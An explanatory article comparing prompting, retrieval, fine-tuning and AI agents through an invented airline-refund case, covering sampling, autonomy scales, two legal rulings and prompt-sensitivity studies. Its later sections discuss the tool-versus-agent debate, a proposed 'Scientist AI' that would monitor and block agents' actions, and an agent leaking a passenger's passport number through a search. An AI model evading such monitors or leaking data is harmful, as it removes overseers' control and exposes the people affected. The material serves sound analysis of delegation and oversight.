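# Retrieval, prompting and fine-tuning compared with AI agents: how reliable each is and how much is delegated to it

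## Four ways to use a language model, and who decides in each

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Businesses and public offices use language models to answer questions, sort messages and draft letters, and there are four common ways to adapt a model to a particular job. They can write instructions and examples for it (prompting), have software fetch relevant documents and add them to its input (retrieval), or train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning). These three normally produce an answering system, which returns a text or a label that a person acts on. The fourth way is to build an agent, in which the model chooses steps such as a search, a change to a file or a payment, and software carries them out.

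An invented case helps compare the four designs. A passenger asks an airline for a refund because it has moved her flight by five hours and she can no longer take it. She has the cheapest kind of ticket. Under the airline's fare rule, such tickets are not refundable unless the airline moves the departure by more than three hours. She is therefore entitled to the refund, but someone who read only the first half of the rule would refuse her. Someone or something must read the message, find the fare rule, judge whether she is eligible, issue the refund, and reply. The designs divide these five steps differently between people, ordinary software and the model.

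### How the model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the prediction error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The weights stay fixed once training ends. To write a reply, the model predicts one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text.

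A model's context is all the text it has before it when it makes a prediction. For the airline, this consists of the instructions, any examples and documents, the passenger's message and the reply so far. The prediction depends on the weights and the context, so anyone who wants different output from the same model has to change one or the other. Prompting and retrieval change the context, and fine-tuning changes the weights. An agent differs in what the surrounding software does with the output.

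Two runs on the same message can give different results. The model gives every possible next token a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws a token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this draw, called sampling, as a weighted random choice. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the next word of a verdict is "yes" with a probability of 70% and "no" with 30%. At temperature 1 these probabilities stay the same, at 0.5 they become about 84% and 16%, and at zero the software always picks "yes".

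Temperature zero should therefore make every run identical, but according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the models that companies offer over the internet still vary at that setting. Part of the reason is rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A machine that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same sum each time, but the order can change between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on the laboratory's work, explains that servers process a request in a batch with other users' requests, and that the make-up of the batch changes from run to run. The size of the batch can alter the order of the additions. The resulting differences are in the last digit of a score, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they can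 reverse the choice when the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores.

A changed token then becomes part of the context for every later token. In a draft letter, this may only change the wording. If the token is a verdict's "yes" or "no", the passenger gets a different outcome. Engineers can remove much of the variation by fixing the random numbers used to pick tokens and by running server software whose results do not depend on the batch. An airline that rents its model from another company may control neither.

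### Three designs that return an answer

Prompting changes only the context. The clerk or a programmer writes an instruction ("decide whether this passenger is owed a refund under the rule below"), adds the rule and the message, and gets back a verdict or a draft reply. In few-shot prompting the context also holds a few worked examples, say five earlier messages with the correct verdict for each, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) established this as a general method with GPT-3. The model's context held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples in most of the tasks tested. The paper distinguishes few-shot prompting from one-shot prompting, which gives a single example, and zero-shot prompting, which gives only an instruction. None of the three changes the model's weights, so someone has to supply the instruction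 and any examples again with each new request.

Retrieval also works through the context, but software selects what goes into it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which is still known as RAG. The researchers split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One program turned each passage into a list of numbers, and a second turned the question into a list of the same length. The search scored passages by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The model then received the highest-scoring passages joined to the question. An airline would do the same with its fare rules, and when a rule changed, it would replace the document without changing the model.

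The original RAG system combined retrieval with fine-tuning. Lewis and his co-authors trained both the program that encodes the question and the model that writes the answer, and kept only the encoding of the documents fixed. People now use the term RAG more loosely. Türkoğlu counts retrieval among the methods that add something while the model answers and leave its weights unchanged, and many systems now called RAG involve no training by the organisation that runs them.

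Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The airline would collect past messages with its clerks' verdicts or replies, and train the model further on those pairs until its output resembles the clerks'. In 2020, Brown and colleagues described this as the most common approach of recent years and said it usually needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Some later methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small additional set, which takes far less memory. The output is again a text or a label. What the model learned from the examples is stored in the weights, so the context can be short, but a change in the fare rule doesn't affect the output until somebody trains the model again or states the new rule in the context.

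The term "fine-tuning" can mislead newcomers, because most models on sale have already been fine-tuned once. Their makers train them on instructions paired with example answers, and often on people's preferences between answers, so that they respond to a request instead of continuing it as text. As a design choice, fine-tuning means a further round of training for one organisation's own task.

### Tool calls, agents and fixed workflows

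None of this lets a model pay anybody. For that it needs a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the guide for programmers who use that company's models, breaks the exchange into five stages:

1. The application sends the model a request, along with a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model returns a tool call, for example the name of a refund function with a booking number and an amount.
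3. The application runs the corresponding code.
4. It sends the result back to the model as part of the context.
5. The model produces a final answer or asks for another tool.

The model still only writes text. The developer's code makes the payment when it receives that text, and the developer can have the code check the amount first. By default, the model chooses whether to call tools and how many to call, but the developer can force a particular call, shorten the list of available tools or forbid calls altogether. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in information the application already has. For example, if the passenger has selected her booking on the website, the code can supply the booking number, so the model cannot refund the wrong ticket.

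An agent puts tool calls in a loop. The model chooses a call, receives the result, chooses again, and decides when to stop. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reason-and-act form of this loop, in which the model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. A thought is text that has no effect outside the context, such as a plan or a note on what is still missing. An action goes to the software, and the observation is what comes back. At step t the model produces its next move from the whole record so far, (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where o is an observation and a is an action. Thoughts are added to the record too. In the experiments on factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. The finish action let the model decide when to stop, though in one variant the researchers' code ended the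 run after five or seven steps and switched to another method.

*A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) describes much the same loop in agents that now work for retailers and travel companies. The model reasons about a goal, acts through tools and observes the results until it reaches the goal. The difference is that these agents' tools are more consequential than an encyclopaedia search.

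A fixed workflow falls between the answering system and the agent. A programmer sets the order of model calls and tool calls beforehand. The airline's code might ask the model to sort the incoming message and, if the label is "refund", look up the booking and its fare rule in a database. It would then ask the model whether a refund is due, pay it if the answer is yes, and ask the model to write a reply. A wrong label would send the message down the wrong branch, but the model cannot add a step, skip one or start another search. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction, defining workflows as systems in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process.

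Not everyone uses the word "agent" in this way. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition and cite Anthropic's alongside OpenAI's, which is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A fixed workflow that pays refunds unattended would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. The narrower definition is more useful for judging a system because it depends on whether a programmer or the model sets the order of the steps, which can be checked in the code.

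Some systems still fall on the border between workflows and agents. In one arrangement, a model divides a job into parts that nobody listed in advance and passes them to other models. Anthropic counts this as a workflow. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft describes a scale from the model deciding everything to code deciding everything, and suggests asking at each step whether the model, the code or a person should decide. It says most systems in real use combine the two, with a workflow for the overall process and agents inside some of the steps.

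The other designs can be combined just as freely. *ReAct* uses all four. Its main experiments used few-shot prompting, with the model's weights frozen and one to six worked examples in its context. On the factual questions, the model searched for its own evidence. This was an early case of agentic retrieval, in which the model decides whether to search, what to search for and how often. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on records of 3,000 successful runs of the loop. Most agents today run on instructions in a prompt, many retrieve documents, and some use a model fine-tuned for the task. So when a supplier describes a product as "RAG" or "fine-tuned", the buyer still does not know who controls the steps.

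### Who takes each step of the refund

The table gives each design in its plain form, with a clerk between the answering systems and the passenger.

| Step | Prompting | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Fixed workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | Model | Model | Model | Model, when the code calls it | Model |
| Find the fare rule | Clerk, who puts it in the prompt | Search software | Nobody; the model relies on patterns from past cases | Code, by a set lookup | Model, which chooses the searches |
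| Judge eligibility | Model proposes, clerk decides | Model proposes, clerk decides | Model proposes, clerk decides | Model or code, at a set point | Model |
| Pay | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | Code, if the verdict is yes | Model requests, software pays |
| Reply | Model drafts, clerk sends | Model drafts, clerk sends | Model drafts, clerk sends | Model writes, code sends | Model writes and requests sending |

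The first three columns differ only in the second row, but this difference matters to the clerk because it determines what she can check the verdict against. With prompting she chose the rule herself, with retrieval she can read the rule that the search returned, and with fine-tuning alone she gets a verdict without a rule.

The example also assumes that a clerk stands between the system and the passenger. An airline can instead connect the retrieval system to the chat window on its website, so that replies go straight to the passenger. The system still pays nothing and changes no record, but the passenger may give up a valid claim because of what she reads.

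Payment is the step in the agent's column that varies most in practice. OpenAI lists refunds for lost orders among the things a tool might do, and Anthropic includes them among the actions that software can carry out for a customer-support agent. Shazal and Koen, writing on the website of Anthropic's Claude models, recommend a stricter rule that no tool call from the model moves money. The model can only prepare the refund, and a person or a policy then applies it. For changes to a shop's prices or campaigns, for instance, the server numbers each proposal, and the function that applies proposals accepts only numbers approved outside the model's control.

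"A person or a policy" covers two different situations. If a clerk has to press a button before the passenger gets her money, the process has an approval point, and the agent's fourth row is much like the clerk's own. If the policy is a line of code that approves every refund below 300 euros, nobody at the airline decides on this refund, and the payment follows from the model's verdict, as it does in the fixed workflow. Delegated scope is the set of choices and actions that take effect without a person deciding on them. It can differ greatly between two airlines that both truthfully report using an agent that cannot move money, so it has to be measured separately for each system.

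## Deciding how much a system may do without a person

An airline can decide what its refund system may do without a clerk before it chooses between a prompt, a search system and an agent. The people who run the refund desk can write these rules themselves, and the rules stay useful when the airline changes its model or supplier. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, gives a similar reason for defining autonomy by visible behaviour and decision-making authority, which is that definitions based on what a particular model can do soon go out of date.

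Five questions produce the description:

1. Who picks the next step: a person, code written beforehand, or the model?
2. Which actions take effect without a person's approval?
3. Can somebody undo those actions, and at what cost?
4. How many steps run before a person looks?
5. What data and accounts can the system reach?

How much anyone can test in advance depends on who picks the next step. In a fixed workflow, the airline can list every path a message may take and try each one. An agent chooses its own steps, so the airline can list only the tools it may call. Six tools and ten steps allow more than 60 million sequences of calls, so the airline has to test a sample and rely on limits for the rest.

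The list of actions the system takes without approval should include replies and refusals as well as payments. A reply takes effect when the passenger reads it. A refusal also takes effect, but it is easy to leave off the list because no money moves.

Whether somebody can undo an action depends on the setting. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves its changes in version control, where a programmer can restore the previous version, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Refunds fall in between. The airline can try to recover a mistaken payment, and it can reverse a mistaken refusal by paying later. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and while the payment appears in the accounts, the refusal is noticed only if the passenger complains or a clerk rereads the case.

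A system can take many steps before a person looks, both within one case and across many cases. An agent may make fifteen calls on a single refund before a clerk sees the result. A desk that handles 400 claims a day and reviews its log every Friday may have sent out 2,000 decisions before the review. The clerk also has to know when to take over. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of agents misunderstood when they needed to do so.

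The data and accounts a system can access limit the damage it can do. An agent that logs in as a clerk can do whatever the clerk's account allows, which may include changing bookings that have nothing to do with refunds. Read-only access carries some risk too. If a system can read passenger records and search the web, it could send a passport number to an outside server as part of a search.

### Two scales for the person's part

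Researchers graded automation long before language models, mostly for machines that people supervise. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper draws on an older ten-step scale by Sheridan and Verplank to describe these degrees. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes one action and carries it out if the person approves. One step up, the person has a limited time to veto the action, and above that the computer acts first and reports afterwards. At the top, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

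In the refund case, acquiring information means reading the message and finding the fare rule. Analysis means working out that a five-hour change exceeds the three-hour limit. The decision is that the airline owes the refund, and the action is to pay it and reply. A retrieval system that drafts for a clerk automates most of the first two stages, proposes a decision and takes no action. "Partly automated" would describe both that system and one in which a clerk types in the facts and the software pays. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to look up fare rules now needs a different skill, checking whether software has found the right one.

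*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user. Its scale is based on the user's role in the whole job and has five roles. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plans and can pause it, but may have no direct way to take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached an action that requires the approver's signature. An observer can read the log and press an emergency stop.

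Feng and colleagues illustrate all five roles with one agent, keeping the model, tools and request the same. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. As an observer, the user waits while the agent chooses sources, analyses the data and writes the report. This is a thought experiment and was not tested in a trial, but it is enough to show that a developer can vary an agent's autonomy without changing the technology.

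They also propose a way to measure an agent's autonomy. A tester first runs the agent without any help, then adds approvals, advice and finally joint work until the agent reaches a set success rate. The level of help at that point determines the agent's level of autonomy. This measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much its operator requires. An airline, for example, may require a clerk's approval even if the agent could manage without it. For a system in use, the settings and logs are therefore better evidence.

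Neither scale measures how much harm a mistake could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can call only a calculator. It has high autonomy and can affect very little. An agent that asks before each payment has less autonomy, but it can do far more damage if a clerk approves the requests without reading them. Feng and colleagues concede a similar point, that when a simple approval is all that stops an agent from earning money, the agent is about as risky as one that needs no approval. The scales are therefore most useful for describing who picks the steps and when a person looks, but whether an action can be reversed and how much it can affect have to be assessed separately.

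### Three refund systems compared

Suppose three airlines handle refund claims differently. The first fine-tunes a model on past verdicts to label each claim "owed" or "not owed". Code sends a refusal letter for every claim labelled "not owed", and clerks handle the rest. At the second airline, an agent reads bookings and fare rules, with no limit on its searches, and gives the clerk a file with a recommendation. The third airline's agent has the same information but can also write to passengers and pay refunds below 300 euros.

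| Question | Classifier that refuses | Agent that only reads | Agent that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next step? | Code | Model | Model |
| What takes effect unapproved? | Every refusal | Searches only | Replies, and payments below 300 euros |
| Can somebody undo it? | Yes, if the passenger objects | Nothing to undo | Payments sometimes; sent replies no |
| How many steps run before a person looks? | All of them, for a refused claim | Many searches, but none that affects a passenger | All of them, for a small refund |
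| What is within reach? | The claim and the outgoing letter | Bookings and fare rules | Bookings, fare rules, email and payments |

The classifier is the least sophisticated of the three. It chooses no steps and has no tools, and many people would hesitate to call it an agent, but it still closes cases. It could easily close the case of the passenger from the earlier example, who holds the cheapest kind of ticket. If clerks correctly refused most past claims on such tickets, the model may have learned to connect the cheap fare with a refusal and give too little weight to the five-hour change. No clerk would then see her message unless she wrote again.

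The agent that only reads has far more freedom in how it works but much less power over the outcome, so technique and scope are separate choices. The airline could change the fine-tuned classifier's scope without retraining it by sending its "not owed" cases to a clerk. Zheng and colleagues base their framework on this separation. They treat a system's ability as an upper limit on the autonomy an organisation may grant it, and they expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three of their five levels, where a person acts, decides or supervises.

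However, the second airline's column assumes that the clerk actually decides. If she forwards every recommendation, the agent's file determines the outcome just as the classifier's label does, and the organisation chart alone will not show this. Two legal cases depended on what happened to the output of a system that could not carry out anything itself.

### A chatbot's answer and a credit score

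*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within the week. But a page linked in the chatbot's answer stated that the airline's policy ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

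People often cite the Air Canada case as a warning about language models, but the decision does not establish that the airline's chatbot used one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. The conversation also took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still chose from prepared answers. The ruling would apply to either kind of chatbot. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told a customer, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

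The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, so it is also imprecise to say that the chatbot's promise bound the airline. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its information accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It therefore awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate, with taxes and charges recalculated, which came to 650.88 dollars plus interest and fees.

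Under the five questions, the chatbot had a larger scope than its inability to issue refunds suggests. Air Canada's employees kept the refund decision and refused Moffatt's request, but the airline had delegated telling customers the rule to the chatbot, and Moffatt relied on its answer when he bought the tickets. The link to the correct page didn't help the airline, since the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. An airline should not assume that adding sources to its chatbot's answers makes passengers responsible for checking them. This is one tribunal member's decision under Canadian law, though the facts would be much the same anywhere.

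The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a dispute over a credit score in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses statistics to estimate how likely people are to repay a loan, and sends the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

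The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself such a decision when the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. The agency would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

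Such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

The ruling depends heavily on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that this finding makes the score a decision. The same score could fall outside Article 22 at a lender that treats it as one factor among several. The scope of an answering system therefore depends on what recipients do with its output, and can change while the software stays the same.

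The judgment is a reason for the second airline to count how often its clerks depart from the agent's recommendation. A rate near zero is a warning, although it could also mean that the recommendations are good. Only cases with a known error would show whether clerks are following good recommendations or accepting whatever the agent recommends. It is unclear whether a refused refund affects a passenger enough for Article 22 to apply. Refusal of credit is one of the regulation's examples, but a refused claim for a few hundred euros may be less serious.

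The European Commission has proposed changing the article so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, a change that the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) opposes. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states left that change out. The member states approved a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) explains that they must still agree the final wording with the Commission and with Parliament, which had yet to adopt its own position.

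### The dispute over keeping AI as a tool

In both cases, the systems only informed people. AI researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether limiting much more capable systems to that role would make them safe.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for building tools instead of agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research group concerned with dangerous AI. He described an agent and a tool that make the same calculation of which action would best serve a given aim. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route better than most drivers can but leaves them free to ignore it. The argument holds only if developers can separate the calculation from the execution and the person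 in between would recognise a bad plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, mainly disputed the second premise in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a driver can judge a route because she knows what she wants from it and the map shows nearly all that matters, but a plan for something like curing a disease has too many consequences to display. The program would have to choose which ones to mention, and to choose well it would need to know what people care about, which is much of the problem the display was meant to avoid. This reply is strong for plans that nobody can check, but weak for a two-line fare rule that a clerk can read for herself. The SCHUFA case adds a more ordinary difficulty, since the banks could disregard the score but almost never did.

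Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, doubted that tool AIs would last even if they were safer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that a system that waits for a person is slower and more expensive than one that acts, so competitors will remove the person. It also argues that a system that can choose what to look up, how long to compute and which data to learn from will give better answers, so even a buyer who only wants information will prefer an agent.

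The best reply to the economic claim is that mistakes are part of the cost of acting, and courts and regulators can raise that cost. Air Canada paid for its chatbot's error, and Article 22 makes some fully automated decisions unlawful however cheap they are. The law helps only where someone detects the mistake and can trace it to the company. Branwen seems to me largely right about ability, but that claim supports less than his title implies. An agent needs freedom over its steps to choose searches and compute for longer, but it doesn't need permission to pay, send or delete. The second airline's agent could have most of that advantage while a clerk still makes the decision.

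*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, takes a firmer position. It defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code without limits set in advance, which excludes much of what companies now sell as agents. Its main premise is that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Feng and colleagues give the best counterexamples. An agent in a sealed test environment cannot affect the outside world, and some information may be so complex that a person who intervenes makes the result worse. The premise is plausible when everything else is equal, but systems are rarely equal in what they can affect and whether their actions can be undone. For example, an unsupervised calculator is safer than a supervised agent with access to the company's bank account. This objection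 is weaker for the unrestricted systems that Mitchell and her colleagues want to rule out, because an agent that can run any code has no fixed limit on what it can affect.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a way to build something like Karnofsky's tool. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, both with explicit estimates of uncertainty. It would have no goals in the world. Their premise is that great ability becomes dangerous when it comes with goals and the means to pursue them, and that developers can build the ability without them. Branwen's economic argument applies fully here, since a rival may prefer a system that acts. Another objection is that other people can connect a predictor to tools, as developers already do with language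 models.

Bengio and colleagues expect others to build agents anyway, and suggest using the Scientist AI as a guard over them. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. The predictor would not choose steps or hold accounts, but its estimate would take effect without a person's approval, much as SCHUFA's score did at the banks. Delegating the decision to block may be sensible when the action is a dangerous command to a chemical plant and an engineer can lift a mistaken block within minutes. If the action is paying the passenger's refund, a mistaken block would be another refusal that nobody at the airline decided on.

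## Prompting with instructions and examples

An airline that wants to try a language model on its refund claims will usually start with a prompt containing instructions and examples. A clerk can write one in an afternoon and see the effect of any change at once, because the model needs no further training. Researchers call this method in-context learning.

### How examples steer the output

Suppose the prompt contains four past messages, each followed by the verdict "owed" or "not owed", and ends with a new passenger's message that still needs a verdict. The examples put most of the next token's probability on those two verdicts. In the notation of *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025), the output y follows the distribution p(y | d₁, d₂, …, d_K, x), where x is the new message and each d is an example with its label. Swapping one example can therefore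 change the probability of each verdict.

Including examples in a prompt can help a good deal. According to Türkoğlu, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly without examples and 71.2% with them. Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples taught the model new tasks or helped it recognise tasks from its training.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether language models learn the link between a text and its label from the examples in a prompt. They gave six models, including GPT-3, examples with random labels on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, normally with 16 examples in the context. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, which suggests that the models did not rely much on the examples to learn that link.

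Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When the examples did not pair a text with a label, the model did about as well as with no examples, or worse.

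The examples therefore mainly showed the model what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how an answer should look. The model had already learned in training that "beautiful film" is praise. Min and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may not work when the model has not already learned how a task's inputs relate to its labels. The airline's three-hour limit could easily be such a case, since the airline invented it. Four examples may get the model to answer "owed" or "not owed" without conveying what separates the two, so the clerk should write out the rule.

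Wrong labels can still hurt performance. The small losses are averages, and one model lost nearly 14 points on a set of phrases from financial news. Min and colleagues also cite later work in which reversed rather than random labels lowered accuracy substantially. The models Min and colleagues tested are now old, and they only conjectured that the finding would hold for models trained to follow instructions.

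### Writing and testing a prompt

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. **Write the instruction.** It should contain the rule, its exceptions and what to do when a fact is missing. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, recommends that whoever writes the prompt work with someone who knows the subject. At the airline this is the refund clerk, who knows whether a flight moved to the previous evening counts.
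2. **Choose the examples.** Real messages are better than invented ones, and the set should include each verdict and a few borderline claims. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples.
3. **Order them.** The verdicts should alternate, so that the prompt doesn't end in a run of refusals.
4. **Fix the output format.** The prompt should list the permitted labels and say where the label goes. If code reads the answer, the code should reject anything else.
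5. **Test it.** The clerk sets aside past claims with known verdicts that do not appear among the examples, and runs each one several times. She then rewords the instruction, shuffles the examples and runs the test again.

The model can write the rewordings for the last step, but *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can't assess which are most effective. Comparing the rewordings also requires enough test cases. With 100 test claims, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a two-point advantage for one wording may be due to chance.

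### Layout, order and label bias

The layout of a prompt can change how accurately a model performs a task. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested ten layouts on each of 53 tasks, with the same examples in the same order. The layouts differed only in details such as the punctuation after a heading, spacing, capital letters and numbering style. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem, and a layout that suited one model often did not suit another.

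An airline can detect this failure by changing only the layout and checking whether accuracy on the same test claims changes. A single answer doesn't reveal it, because a wrong "not owed" looks just like a right one. The airline has to repeat the test if it switches to another model, even if it keeps the same prompt.

The order of the examples can matter as much. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) used four labelled film reviews as examples and tried all 24 possible orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones, while others gave about 50%, the same as guessing. With the same order, one version of GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the next smaller version scored 51.6%. Order made little difference to the largest GPT-3 model on film reviews, but that model's accuracy still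 varied on a test of whether sentences were subjective or objective.

With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to find good orders without any labelled test cases. They had the model generate sample texts, ran every order on them, and preferred orders whose predicted labels had high entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of texts that receive each label. With two labels, an even split gives 0.69 and a nine-to-one split gives 0.33. Choosing orders this way improved accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across eleven tasks.

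That method can mislead a refund desk because it assumes that an even split between approvals and refusals is healthy. If clerks have refused nine claims in ten for good reasons, a prompt that refuses nine in ten may be working properly. It is better to compare the prompt's refusal rate with the rate for past claims of the same kind.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) attributed much of the lopsidedness in GPT-3's answers to three biases. The model tended to choose labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general. In one test, the prompt gave three positive reviews followed by a negative one, and the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. When sorting encyclopaedia entries by topic, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the set held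 equal numbers of both.

### Correcting a biased label

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to correct the bias without further training. They kept the prompt but replaced the new input with one that had no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability for that input, so any difference measures the prompt's bias. They then divided the label probabilities for each real input by those for the empty one.

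Suppose a prompt sorts passengers' comments into positive and negative. The empty input yields 0.7 positive and 0.3 negative, and a real comment yields 0.6 and 0.4. The calculation runs as follows:

- positive: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857
- negative: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333
- the two add up to 2.190, so the corrected probabilities are 0.857 / 2.190 = 0.39 positive and 1.333 / 2.190 = 0.61 negative.

With two labels, the correction is equivalent to moving the cut-off for a positive label, in this case from 0.5 to 0.7, the model's probability of "positive" for the empty input. The real comment's probability was 0.6, so its label changes from positive to negative.

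Zhao and colleagues averaged the results from three empty inputs, and the correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. Lu and colleagues confirmed that it helps, but still found large differences between orders of the examples after it was applied. The correction also requires the label probabilities, which a supplier may not provide, and assumes that the model gives its verdict without reasoning first. If either condition fails, the clerk can submit an empty message a few dozen times and count the verdicts. The best result would be a reply that there is no claim to judge. If most runs return "not owed", the prompt needs revising.

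### What holds for newer models

Most of these findings come from older models that a company would be unlikely to choose for a refund desk today. The advice has changed most for reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its own reasoning model, reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". It advises users to describe the problem and the output format and leave out examples, but gives no figures with this advice.

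Examples do not always lower DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) had the model sort Amazon reviews into five classes from strongly negative to strongly positive. Accuracy was 76.8% without examples, 91.3% with 30 and 82.6% with 50. They used only one randomly chosen set for each number of examples, so some of the variation may be due to which reviews were chosen. Still, every set gave higher accuracy than no examples. A possible explanation is that the line between "positive" and "strongly positive" is a convention, which examples can show, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on convention. The refund desk handles both kinds of question, so it should run its test claims with and without examples.

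*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of models' measured sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities of fixed answer options or look for an exact string, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma 2 on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

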